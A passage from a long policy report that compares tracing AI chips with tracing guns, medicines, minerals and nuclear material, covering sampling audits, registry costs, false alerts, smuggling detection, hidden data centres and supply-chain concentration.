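- Officials recognise a substitute. If a false label or replica fooled them half the time, the chance of detection with 60 requests would fall from 95% to about 78%.

If all 60 chips arrive, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the stock is missing, but an owner who had sold only 50 of the 10,000 would still pass about three times out of four. BIS couldn't tell from a single failure how many chips are missing, so it would need to follow up with an audit.

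Returning a chip is easier with some machines than with others. Avellar and Grunewald argue that requests to return chips would add little to the replacements that data centres already make, and this seems right for eight-chip servers with removable modules. In Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, however, technicians may have to remove a board that carries several processors, so an owner might reasonably prefer a visit from an inspector.

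### Numbers of units and the cost of tracing them

A tracing system has to handle far more units of some of the five goods than of others. The figures below are approximate and don't all measure the same thing, because officials count some goods by the unit and others by weight or by site.

| Good | What is counted | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Nvidia Blackwell packages, first four quarters of shipments | 3 million |
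| Firearms | Guns made in the United States in a year | 10 million, with large swings |
| Medicines | Prescription packs under the EU's verification rules in a year | 10 billion |
| Minerals | World mine output in 2024, in tonnes of metal | Tin 300,000; tungsten 81,000; gold 3,300; tantalum 2,100 |
| Nuclear material | Facilities and other locations under IAEA safeguards | 1,300 |

The chip figure comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who announced in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. He was counting dies, and each package has two. A registry would have to specify which unit to count, because if a seller reported dies and the buyer reported packages, half the shipment would appear to be missing. Shipments have grown since then, and the table leaves out other makers, but the number of chips is still tiny compared with the number of medicine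 packs.

The cost per chip can be very low. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that checking location by timing signals to and from a chip would cost under $1 million for firmware development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, or at most about 0.04% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. The estimate excludes the registry, the inspectors and the investigations, which would probably cost more. Random returns would also be cheap for a large owner. If each of 60 returns cost $1,000 in freight, insurance and labour, the cost for a stock of 10,000 chips would be $6 per chip, or 0.02% of the price. An owner of 100 chips would need nearly as many returns for the same assurance, at several hundred dollars per chip.

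Such costs are much harder to absorb in the price of medicines. Adding one cent to each pack would cost Europe €100 million a year and take up 0.5% of the price of a €2 box of generic tablets. That is more than ten times the share for the chip servers, even though the cost per unit is hundreds of times smaller. For ore, the amount of work depends on the size of the sack. A thousand tonnes fills 20,000 sacks of 50 kg, and the central African scheme requires two tags and two logbook entries for each.

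The cost of tracing guns depends more on how many traces police request than on how many guns there are. Nobody could check the whole American stock against records, because federal law forbids the government to build a central registry of ordinary firearms and their owners. The IAEA, by contrast, has had a safeguards budget of around €150 million a year for relatively few locations, or about €115,000 each. A chip regulator could hardly afford that for every small owner, but an AI data centre with 10,000 accelerators has about $300 million worth of chips, and the same sum would be less than 0.04% of their value.

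### Alerts from billions of packs

Even a small error rate produces many alerts in a system as large as Europe's for checking medicines. Pharmacy scans became compulsory in most of the EU in February 2019. The bodies that run the system aimed to keep alerts below 0.05% of scans, or one in 2,000, but the rate was far higher in the early months. Even at the target rate, ten billion scans a year would produce five million alerts.

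Nearly all of these alerts were false. Some manufacturers shipped packs before uploading the serial numbers. Scanners with the wrong keyboard setting swapped letters such as Y and Z, and some pharmacists scanned a pack twice, so it looked like a copy. If, for illustration, one pack in a million were falsified and the system caught every one, 10,000 of five million alerts would be real, or one in 500. A pharmacist who knows this will be tempted to blame the scanner. Several countries let pharmacies keep dispensing packs with alerts while the companies corrected their data.

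The system can still catch a serious fake. In October 2023 the European Medicines Agency warned that wholesalers in the EU and Britain had received injection pens falsely labelled as Ozempic, the diabetes drug. The boxes had serial numbers from genuine packs, but the database showed those numbers as inactive when people scanned the boxes.

In the United States, under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, each seller sends the buyer an electronic file with the serial numbers in the shipment. No central database checks every pack at the pharmacy counter, so there is no national alert rate to compare with Europe's. The typical failure is a file that is missing or doesn't match the boxes, and the buyer may have to set the medicine aside until the seller sends a correct one. Congress had set a deadline of November 2023 for the full system, but the Food and Drug Administration put off enforcement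 for a year and then granted staggered exemptions. Companies weren't exchanging data reliably enough, and the agency worried that strict enforcement would interrupt the supply of good medicines.

A chip registry would have the same kinds of error, but far fewer. At one false alert per 2,000 checks, three million chips checked once a year would produce 1,500 false alerts. An agency with a few dozen investigators could plausibly look into all of them, and doing so would be worthwhile because a single missing server may be worth several hundred thousand dollars. The early rates in Europe suggest that false alerts could be more common in the first year or two, when owners would be entering old stock and learning which number to report.

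### Lessons from nuclear arms control

It is harder to say whether all this could support a treaty between rivals than whether it could help BIS find a smuggler. Baker reviewed how states have verified agreements on nuclear materials, missiles and weapons tests. He cautiously concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying limits on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those states had already managed with nuclear agreements.

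To show what this might involve, he sketched a hypothetical treaty in which each state would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, as well as the machines that make them. Chips of data-centre quality would be allowed only in declared factories, data centres, stores and disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them. Inspectors would adapt methods from nuclear treaties, such as short-notice visits, random samples and serial number checks.

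Baker argues that detailed reports are useful even if states lie in them, because a cheat has to invent details that somebody can check. An inspector has to know about most of a country's sites to disprove a national total, but may need only one visit if the government declares a number for each site. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid.

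Past failures of nuclear safeguards mostly involved undeclared sites. The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, most seriously in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb despite inspections. The agency later gained wider rights of access, but it still relied on others to tell it where to look. Baker counts four states where it investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and in three of them the investigation began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. A chip registry has the same weakness, because its records can balance exactly while a thousand undeclared chips are running somewhere else.

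Baker expects the direct cost of inspections to be similar to or lower than what states accepted for nuclear safeguards, although he calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Secrecy could be a bigger obstacle, since companies will fear that inspectors might steal their models. He therefore recommends developing ways to check chips without exposing data. He also recommends that governments set up a limited system early, because he says every strong nuclear regime grew out of a weaker one. His main concern is political will, because in 2023 states gave AI security a fairly low priority and were unlikely to accept expensive checks.

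The optimism depends partly on technology that didn't exist. Baker assumed that verification would use mechanisms built into the chips. Two years later, he and his colleagues were more guarded about these mechanisms and proposed six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features on the chip, and two use separate devices that tap the network or measure things like electric power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and his colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

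The later paper also proposes checking more than the number of chips. To enforce a rule about training, inspectors have to know what the chips were doing. One approach is "compute accounting", in which the operator declares every job and inspectors check that the declared jobs use up the computing time that was available. Estimating use from power meters introduces measurement error, which is also the problem with plutonium.

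As a rough example, a site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors could account for them only to within 5%, about 44 million chip-hours would be in doubt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10^25 operations. That would take about 14 million chip-hours on H100s running at a typical 40% of peak speed. Inspectors who knew the exact number of chips could therefore still miss three training runs of GPT-4's size.

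*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps, while AI is advancing too quickly for governments to wait that long. Belfield accepts that new institutions may take years or decades to build, but thinks they can grow in stages. His plan starts with unique identifiers and a registry, then adds random audits, and later adds features on the chips themselves.

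*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes much stricter rules, with continuous monitoring on site. If inspectors couldn't be confident that chips weren't doing prohibited work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This would be very expensive for the owner, but inspectors would avoid most of the measurement problem, since it is much easier to tell whether a rack is running than what it is computing.

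## Value by weight and how easily each good is hidden

Counting and sampling work only on declared goods. Whether a smuggler can avoid declaring goods depends partly on how much value fits into a small package and partly on whether the package gives off anything a detector can pick up. AI chips are fairly valuable for their weight and easy to disguise in transit, but thousands of them running in one building are much harder to hide than a store of rifles or gold.

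### Price per kilogram

Prices differ between sellers and change quickly, so the figures below are rough.

| Good | Calculation | Price per kg | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drug (Keytruda, 100 mg vial) | $5,900 ÷ 0.03 kg | $200,000 | 2025 |
| Gold | $4,000 per troy ounce ÷ 0.0311 kg | $129,000 | October 2025 |
| Accelerator (H100 card) | $25,000 ÷ 1.2 kg | $21,000 | May 2026 |
| Low-enriched uranium (4.5%) | 9.2 kg of natural uranium × $270 + 6.9 units of enrichment × $220 | $4,000 | Late 2025 |
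| Eight-chip server (B300) | $550,000 ÷ 168 kg | $3,300 | April 2026 |
| 72-chip rack (GB200) | $3 million ÷ 1,360 kg | $2,200 | 2024 |
| Rifle (AR-15 type) | $900 ÷ 3 kg | $300 | 2025 |
| Tantalum ore | $170 per kg of oxide × 30% oxide | $50 | 2024 |

The H100 row combines two versions of the chip. The weight is Nvidia's figure for a plug-in card, while the price is what Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes for the version in eight-chip servers. The B300 server's price comes from *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story in The Standard, and its weight comes from Nvidia's specifications for its own model. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives a US price of about $400,000, or $2,400 per kilogram. Analysts at the bank HSBC estimated the rack price.

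The other rows are even rougher estimates. The drug's boxed weight and the ore's oxide content are assumptions. The uranium figure includes conversion to gas and the enrichment fee, but not the steel shipping cylinder.

On these figures, a kilogram of AI server costs about as much as a kilogram of uranium for reactor fuel. Medicines are at both ends of the scale. At the low end, a €2 box of generic tablets weighing 30 grams costs less than €70 per kilogram.

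The price per kilogram falls sharply from the card to the server because the added weight is mostly steel, fans, power supplies and copper, which are cheap for their weight. Rahman estimates that a server costs 1.64 times as much as the accelerators in it. But an eight-H100 server weighs about 130 kg, or 16 kg per chip, compared with 1.2 kg for the card, so each kilogram of the server is worth only about an eighth as much. A rack adds a cabinet, cooling pipes and a great deal of cable, but this lowers the price per kilogram only slightly further, and different prices could reverse that drop.

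A courier can therefore carry cards but not servers. An ordinary 23 kg suitcase could hold 15 cards worth a total of $375,000, or about $3 million in gold. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese student had flown home from Singapore with six Nvidia chips in his luggage. But moving 100,000 cards would take nearly 7,000 suitcases, and the newest accelerators mostly come in complete servers. Nvidia's B300 server weighs 208 kg in its packaging, so it has to travel as freight, with a waybill, a customs declaration and a forwarding company whose records an investigator can request.

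CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) mentions a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. That would be 300 servers weighing about 39 tonnes. As bare cards, the chips would weigh about 3 tonnes, and gold of the same value would weigh less than one tonne. A smuggler could in principle remove the modules and ship only those, but the buyer would then need compatible servers and people who could install the modules.

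Freight is more of an inconvenience than an obstacle for smugglers. If the boxes can be stacked two high, a 40-foot container holds about 60 B300 servers, or 480 chips, so 100,000 chips would fill about 210 containers, far fewer than a large port handles in a day. Nvidia told Reuters that smuggling is "a recipe for failure" as systems become larger and more complex. The company has an interest in saying this, but it is probably right about racks, which weigh well over a tonne and need liquid cooling and specialist installation.

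### What a border officer can detect

Plutonium is the easiest of these goods to detect in transit. It emits gamma rays and neutrons. Neutrons are rare in ordinary cargo, and because they pass through lead, a smuggler needs a bulky shield to stop them. Many ports and border crossings have radiation portals, tall detector panels that lorries drive between.

Highly enriched uranium is much harder to find. It emits few neutrons, and thin lead absorbs most of its gamma rays. The lead may appear on an X-ray as a dense lump, but an officer still has to decide whether to open the container. In 2002 and 2003 ABC News shipped about 7 kg of depleted uranium to American ports in shielded packaging, and customs officers missed it both times. Depleted uranium can't fuel a bomb, and the United States has installed many more portals since, but shielded uranium is still hard to detect. The portals also react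 to harmless, slightly radioactive cargo such as cat litter and ceramic tiles, so officers get used to false alarms. The officers at Ruse found the uranium because the driver made them suspicious.

Guns emit no radiation, but a rifle has a recognisable outline on an X-ray, so traffickers often take guns apart and ship the pieces among tools or car parts. A portable missile is harder to disguise because its launch tube is about a metre and a half long. Gold also stands out on an X-ray because it is very dense, unless it is shaped like something that belongs in the shipment. In 2024 Hong Kong customs officers seized 146 kg of gold that smugglers had cast as parts for air compressors. Officers can learn very little from an X-ray of ore or stolen medicines, because the lawful and unlawful goods are the same substance.

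Chips have the same problem. An X-ray shows that a box holds electronics, but electronics are among the world's most common cargoes. According to CNAS, Chinese sellers told reporters about cruder methods, such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. An X-ray would expose that lie, so presumably few of those boxes were scanned. Labelling them "computer parts" would be safer because it is nearly true. US officials have hidden trackers in some shipments, but they can do this only with shipments they already suspect.

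Large flows of freight can still show up in trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Part of the gap could be innocent, because customs agencies often disagree about a good's value or country of origin. The statistics also can't identify a particular shipment, and analysts can compare them only after the servers have arrived.

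### Stored goods and running chips

A switched-off chip emits no radiation, heat or radio signal. A few pallets of servers could sit in any dry warehouse, and an inspector would have to open the boxes to know what they were. Plutonium does emit radiation in storage, but a detector has to be fairly close to notice it. Because stored chips are hard to detect, stockpiling is a concern for any future treaty. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states expecting a ban on advanced AI development might buy chips beforehand and hide them, possibly at military sites they would refuse to open.

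An AI chip must eventually run to be useful to its owner, whereas a rifle can remain a threat after decades in a cellar and a gold bar can keep its value without leaving a vault. A running chip uses electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the server's other processors, fans and network equipment roughly doubles this to 1.4 kW. For 100,000 chips, the total is:

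100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW = 140 MW

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 150 MW. Newer chips need more power. Nvidia (2025) lists 14.5 to 15.1 kW for a server with eight B300s, or 1.8 to 1.9 kW per chip, so 100,000 of them would draw about 180 to 190 MW, not counting the building's cooling. But each B300 does much more computing than an H100, so a developer would need fewer for the same job.

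At the other end, 300 H100s would draw about 420 kW, roughly what a large office building might draw on a working day. They would fit in 38 servers on one floor. The owner would need strong air conditioning and might have to ask for a bigger electrical connection, but from the street the building would look like an office. Its electricity use would stand out mainly because it would hardly fall at night.

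### Searching for undeclared data centres

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Smaller sites are harder to find, an effect Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied in *How to Catch a GPU*, assuming a round figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

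| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Transmission lines, a large substation, rows of cooling units |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers that seem too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Cooling equipment is the best clue. A site with 10,000 chips could fit into about 2,000 square metres but would probably need a row of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000 square metre building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 chips lacks this clue because the owner can use air-cooled chillers instead.

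Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW threshold mainly on a test of Joshua Clymer's program for classifying satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, so the test is weak evidence for an exact threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

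It is also easier to recognise a data centre in an image of its site than to find the site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that optical images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding sites from scratch. The study mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Even at that size, features vary by country. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes, for example, that Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings, while American ones usually stand in the open.

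Satellite images can't show how many chips a building holds, and they give only a rough estimate of its power capacity. At Colossus, the Memphis site run by Elon Musk's company xAI, analysts estimated a capacity of 200 to 500 MW from the visible cooling equipment, while the published figure was 300 MW. Overhead images can still expose a specific false claim if the site's location is already known. In 2025, photographs taken from a plane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, while xAI's permit applications covered only 15.

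By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 large sites in North America, Europe and Asia. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an Epoch AI catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Sales and company records linked 15.7 million chips to an owner, though not always to a building. Most of the other 4.5 million probably have lawful owners whom nobody has publicly identified. Allowing for those, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that around a million chips could be unaccounted for. This figure is a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

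Electricity records could narrow the search if utilities cooperate. Unlike most offices and shops, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do refrigerated warehouses, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres use more than 10 MW, which is few enough to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, and a site of that size resembles millions of ordinary commercial customers. A site with its own generators may not appear in a utility's records at all.

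Heat is visible from space too. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes how the British company SatVu mapped the heat from a 700 MW mine at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Such an image can show that a building is in use when its owner claims it is empty, but not whether the machines inside are training an AI model or mining bitcoin.

Chips are harder to find if their owner is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 chips would be difficult but don't rule it out. An owner could put a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, which is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. Baker and colleagues propose checking building designs and visiting sites during construction, as nuclear inspectors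 do, to make sure there are no hidden rooms.

Teague and colleagues examined whether chips could be hidden on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and the warm water probably couldn't be detected from above except in shallow, calm seas. Repairs would be the main problem. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and technicians can't easily reach a sealed capsule under 35 metres of water. Construction would also be conspicuous, because it would require large pressure vessels and one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships able to lay the power cable. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely, which seems right.

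*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Searches would still help find chips that were sold before tracking began or that later escaped it.

### How much has to go missing

How worrying these gaps are depends on how little of each good can do harm. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium is 8 kg, which, radiation aside, would fit in a small bag. A single portable missile, which weighs about as much as a full suitcase, can bring down an airliner. One bad batch of medicine can harm hundreds of patients. In 2012, three contaminated lots of steroid injections from a Massachusetts pharmacy killed more than 60 people. Minerals have no such threshold, because an armed group earns some money from every sack.

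The number of chips someone needs depends on whether they want to train a model or run one. Barnett says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a small cluster with a few chips can run the finished model. Training requires processing an enormous amount of data in a reasonable time, while running one copy mainly requires enough memory to hold the model. The largest open models take up about 1 terabyte. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four could hold such a model, and one eight-chip server has more than enough memory. That server would weigh 168 kg and draw about 15 kW, far too little for a satellite or a utility to notice.

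One server can't do everything that a large data centre can. A company with millions of users needs many thousands of chips, and so would a state that wanted to run a large number of AI researchers. But somebody who wanted help with a single cyberattack might need only one copy of a model. A government that relies on counting chips therefore has a much better chance of preventing the training of a dangerous model than of preventing its use after it has leaked. Barnett recommends restricting training because deletion is almost impossible to prove once copies exist.

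### Smaller and scattered training runs

Even training takes fewer chips each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At a factor of 3, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. At a factor of 60, it would take fewer than 30 after two years. Such a wide range is hard to plan around, but even at the slow end, training that needs a site obvious from space today could be done within about three years at a site drawing less than 10 MW.

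A developer can also split the work between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium cluster that could contribute to a larger run. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, and each site would draw only 7 MW at 1.4 kW per chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. It also quotes the critic Mueller, who calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and argues that governments could control it only by controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

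Rahman, who modelled this kind of training in detail, agrees that it could defeat rules based on the size of a site, but replies that scattered training needs more hardware in total. This is because the sites have to exchange results over slow connections, and their separate copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. In one of his examples, the hardware costs about three times as much as it would in a single data centre, and the penalty grows for larger runs. An owner who hides from satellites this way therefore has to obtain more chips, which gives investigators more chances to notice if a registry covers most of the world's supply. More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and invoices, any of which could lead to a tip-off.

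His numbers are uncertain for the largest runs, because the biggest published experiment of this type used about a hundredth of the computing he considers feasible. He also assumes a good registry exists. Without one, the extra chips would be expensive for the developer but would not alert anyone.

The reply works less well against better algorithms, which reduce the total number of chips needed as well as the size of each site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking from the factory to remain workable for longer than searches for hidden buildings, because it follows each chip regardless of cluster size. But governments could tolerate fewer losses, so inspectors would need larger samples. If the dangerous number of missing chips fell from 1,000 in a million to 100, inspectors would have to make about 30,000 random checks instead of about 3,000.

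## Where production and distribution are concentrated

Tracking chips from the factory is practical only if few factories make them, and a registry also needs a manageable number of sellers to report where the chips go next. Production of AI accelerators is more concentrated than that of guns, medicines or minerals, but their distribution is only partly concentrated because some pass through small resellers after the first sale.

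### From design to server

| Stage | Main firms | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Broadcom | Over 50% and 29% of high-end AI servers (2026 forecast) |
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | Nearly all |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Over 90% of advanced chips (2023) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue (second quarter of 2026) |
| Packaging | TSMC | 86% of high-end cloud accelerators (2027 forecast) |
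| Server assembly | Celestica (for Google), Quanta, Foxconn, Dell | Disputed |

Nvidia designs accelerators but has no factory to make them. Broadcom develops chips with customers such as Google. Chips that Amazon and Google develop with two smaller Taiwanese partners have a design share of almost 9%, according to estimates by the research firm DIGITIMES published in 聯合新聞網's *今年全球AI伺服器出貨將破250萬台 GB300、Neo Cloud、OEM為關鍵* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

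The Dutch firm ASML makes almost all advanced lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto wafers (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). ASML sells only a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year, so a list of them would be short. The list would show who can make advanced chips, but not how many they make or for whom.

TSMC's share of advanced chips comes from *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. More recent figures cover all contract chipmaking, including cheap chips for cars and appliances. TSMC's share of this wider market rose from 64.4% in 2024 (Evertiq, *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share*, 2026) to 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), so fabrication is becoming more concentrated.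 In that quarter, Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had 5.4%.

Three firms make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor die. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) reports that the share of the leader, SK hynix, fell from 64% to 50% in a year. Memory sales could be used to check a chip registry, because each accelerator model takes a fixed number of stacks. If a registry listed 10 million accelerators with eight stacks each, but the memory makers had sold 100 million stacks, the other 20 million would have to be explained.

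Packaging joins the dies and the memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates the leading method, CoWoS, but cannot meet demand. DIGITIMES expects firms other than TSMC to package about 3.7 million of the 26 million high-end cloud accelerators it forecasts for 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Amazon plans to use an Intel method for some chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to do so in 2028. An unnamed executive quoted in The Standard's *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors* said Nvidia was providing billions of dollars to expand packaging at SPIL, another Taiwanese company. A registry would therefore need reports from several packagers within a few years.

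A handful of companies build most AI servers, but estimates of their shares conflict. Foxconn's chairman says the company has reached its goal of making 40% of the world's AI servers, according to Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World's A.I. Servers* (2026). DIGITIMES ranks Foxconn third. Both can't be right on the same measure, because two larger producers would each have more than 40%, bringing the total above 100%. Foxconn may be counting by value or including only some kinds of server.

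### Where a registry could begin

Fabrication is the earliest stage at which a registry could include every chip, because the factory can already identify each die. But some dies fail later, and each B200 needs two working dies. The accelerator exists as a single working unit only after the next stages, packaging and final testing. Server assembly would be too late, since a seller can divert a module before anyone installs it.

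The safest arrangement would probably combine the first two stages. TSMC would register each good die, and the packager would then link the die numbers to a package number and name the first owner. As in nuclear material accounting, every registered die should then be accounted for as packaged, stored or scrapped.

A registry of every designer's chips would be much larger than one based on Nvidia's first three million Blackwell packages. At one false alert per 2,000 checks, 26 million chips checked once a year would produce 13,000 false alerts a year. Each member of a team of 40 investigators would have to clear 325 of them, or more than one every working day. They could manage that if most alerts came from typing errors, but not if each one required a visit.

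### Large customers, distributors and resellers

Most chips go to a few large buyers. DIGITIMES expects large North American cloud companies to take 68% of high-end AI servers in 2026, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. The cloud companies have known data centres and long relationships with their suppliers, so their purchases are easy to record. Google's own chips may never change hands after it installs them.

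It is less clear whether ownership will stay this concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. But the big North American cloud companies' share of new high-end servers is forecast to fall from 78% in 2025 to 68% in 2026. The research firm TrendForce expects a similar fall in their share of Nvidia's rack-sized systems, from about 70% to 60%, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：輝達AI機櫃世代交替 2027年NVL72產值突破7100億美元*.

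Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI are taking up much of the difference. DIGITIMES puts their share at 17%, with nearly 6% for leading AI laboratories and 4% for Chinese cloud companies. That leaves about 5% for everyone else, or roughly 120,000 of the 2.37 million high-end servers. Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, is thought to have bought about 10,000 servers over two years. A registry covering 99% of sales could still miss a scheme of that size.

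Avellar and Grunewald describe how Nvidia's chips reach their users. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. The rest buy through distributors and resellers. There are only a few big distributors, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, and they seldom deal with end customers. They supply resellers, which are mostly small and scattered around the world.

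A registry could require reports from a few distributors without much trouble. For later sales, it would have to rely on hundreds or thousands of resellers, and the dishonest ones would have the most reason not to report. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors follow a random sample of chips through the paperwork, comparing the licence with the invoice, then the carrier's tracking data with the warehouse's receiving report. They rate this method's effectiveness as low, because sellers can forge documents and hide behind complicated company structures.

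### Who is liable after a resale

Suppose Nvidia sells modules to a server builder, which sells the finished servers to a distributor. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Malaysia, which ships them to China without the required licence. The reseller has broken US law even though it is a foreign company. BIS can fine a company for exporting without a required licence even if it made an honest mistake. The maximum fine is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger, so a $120 million order could lead to a fine of $240 million. The fine could be hard to collect if the reseller is a shell company abroad.

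For the distributor, the server builder and Nvidia, liability depends on "knowledge", which under US export regulations includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A distributor whose sales manager had written that a customer was "probably buying for China" would risk liability even if nobody had told him outright.

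A seller who sees no warning signs can usually rely on what the customer says. The warning signs in BIS guidance include customers who won't discuss the end use, decline routine installation, or name a freight company as the final destination. For AI chips, the guidance adds customers who can't show that their data centre has enough power and cooling.

Each resale makes it harder to prove what a supplier knew. Nvidia may never have heard of a reseller that its distributor has met. A registry could change this, because an alert about chips missing from one reseller would be a warning sign for every company that supplied it. After such an alert, Nvidia would find it hard to justify filling that reseller's next order without asking what happened to the missing chips.

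### The other four goods

Nuclear material also comes from a concentrated industry. Four suppliers provide nearly all commercial uranium enrichment: one each in Russia, China and France, and a British-Dutch-German partnership. Even fewer countries reprocess spent fuel on a large scale. Japan began building its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and has postponed its completion more than two dozen times, which suggests how hard this business is to enter. But a weapons program can use a much smaller enrichment plant than commercial fuel production needs. Iran kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002.

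Gunmaking is far more dispersed. The Small Arms Survey has long estimated that more than 1,000 companies in about 100 countries make small arms, ammunition or parts. The United States alone had nearly 17,000 licensed gunmakers in 2020, up from about 2,200 in 2000, according to ATF, the federal firearms agency. Most of them make few guns, but each must keep records that an investigator might need. Home-made guns do not appear in those records. American police recovered about 27,500 suspected home-made guns in 2023, compared with 1,600 in 2017. Hobbyists can finish a gun from a kit in an afternoon, but they cannot make an H100 at home.

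Medicines have many makers and many outlets, with fewer companies in between. The US Food and Drug Administration's catalogue listed roughly 4,800 manufacturing sites in 2023, and Americans fill prescriptions at around 60,000 pharmacies. Three wholesalers, McKesson, Cencora and Cardinal Health, handle more than 90% of distribution. A recall notice sent to those three quickly reaches most of the trade. A falsified drug is more likely to enter through small wholesalers, which buy from one another and sometimes from suppliers they hardly know.

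The minerals trade is most concentrated at smelters and refiners. Researchers have mapped more than 2,000 small mines in eastern Congo, and many millions of people worldwide dig for gold. Electronics companies' reports to US regulators typically list only 300 to 350 smelters and refiners for tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold combined, and only a few dozen process tantalum. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, therefore recommends independent audits of smelters and refiners. An auditor can visit a few dozen tantalum smelters, but couldn't visit thousands of mines often enough to know who controlled each one.

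A smelter is a worse place to start a tracing record than a chip factory. Traders could have mixed in ore from a militia's mine before the shipment reached the smelter, which has to rely on earlier paperwork to show where the ore came from. TSMC makes its dies itself, so it knows their origin, but it still has to know who its customers are.

### TSMC's chips and Huawei

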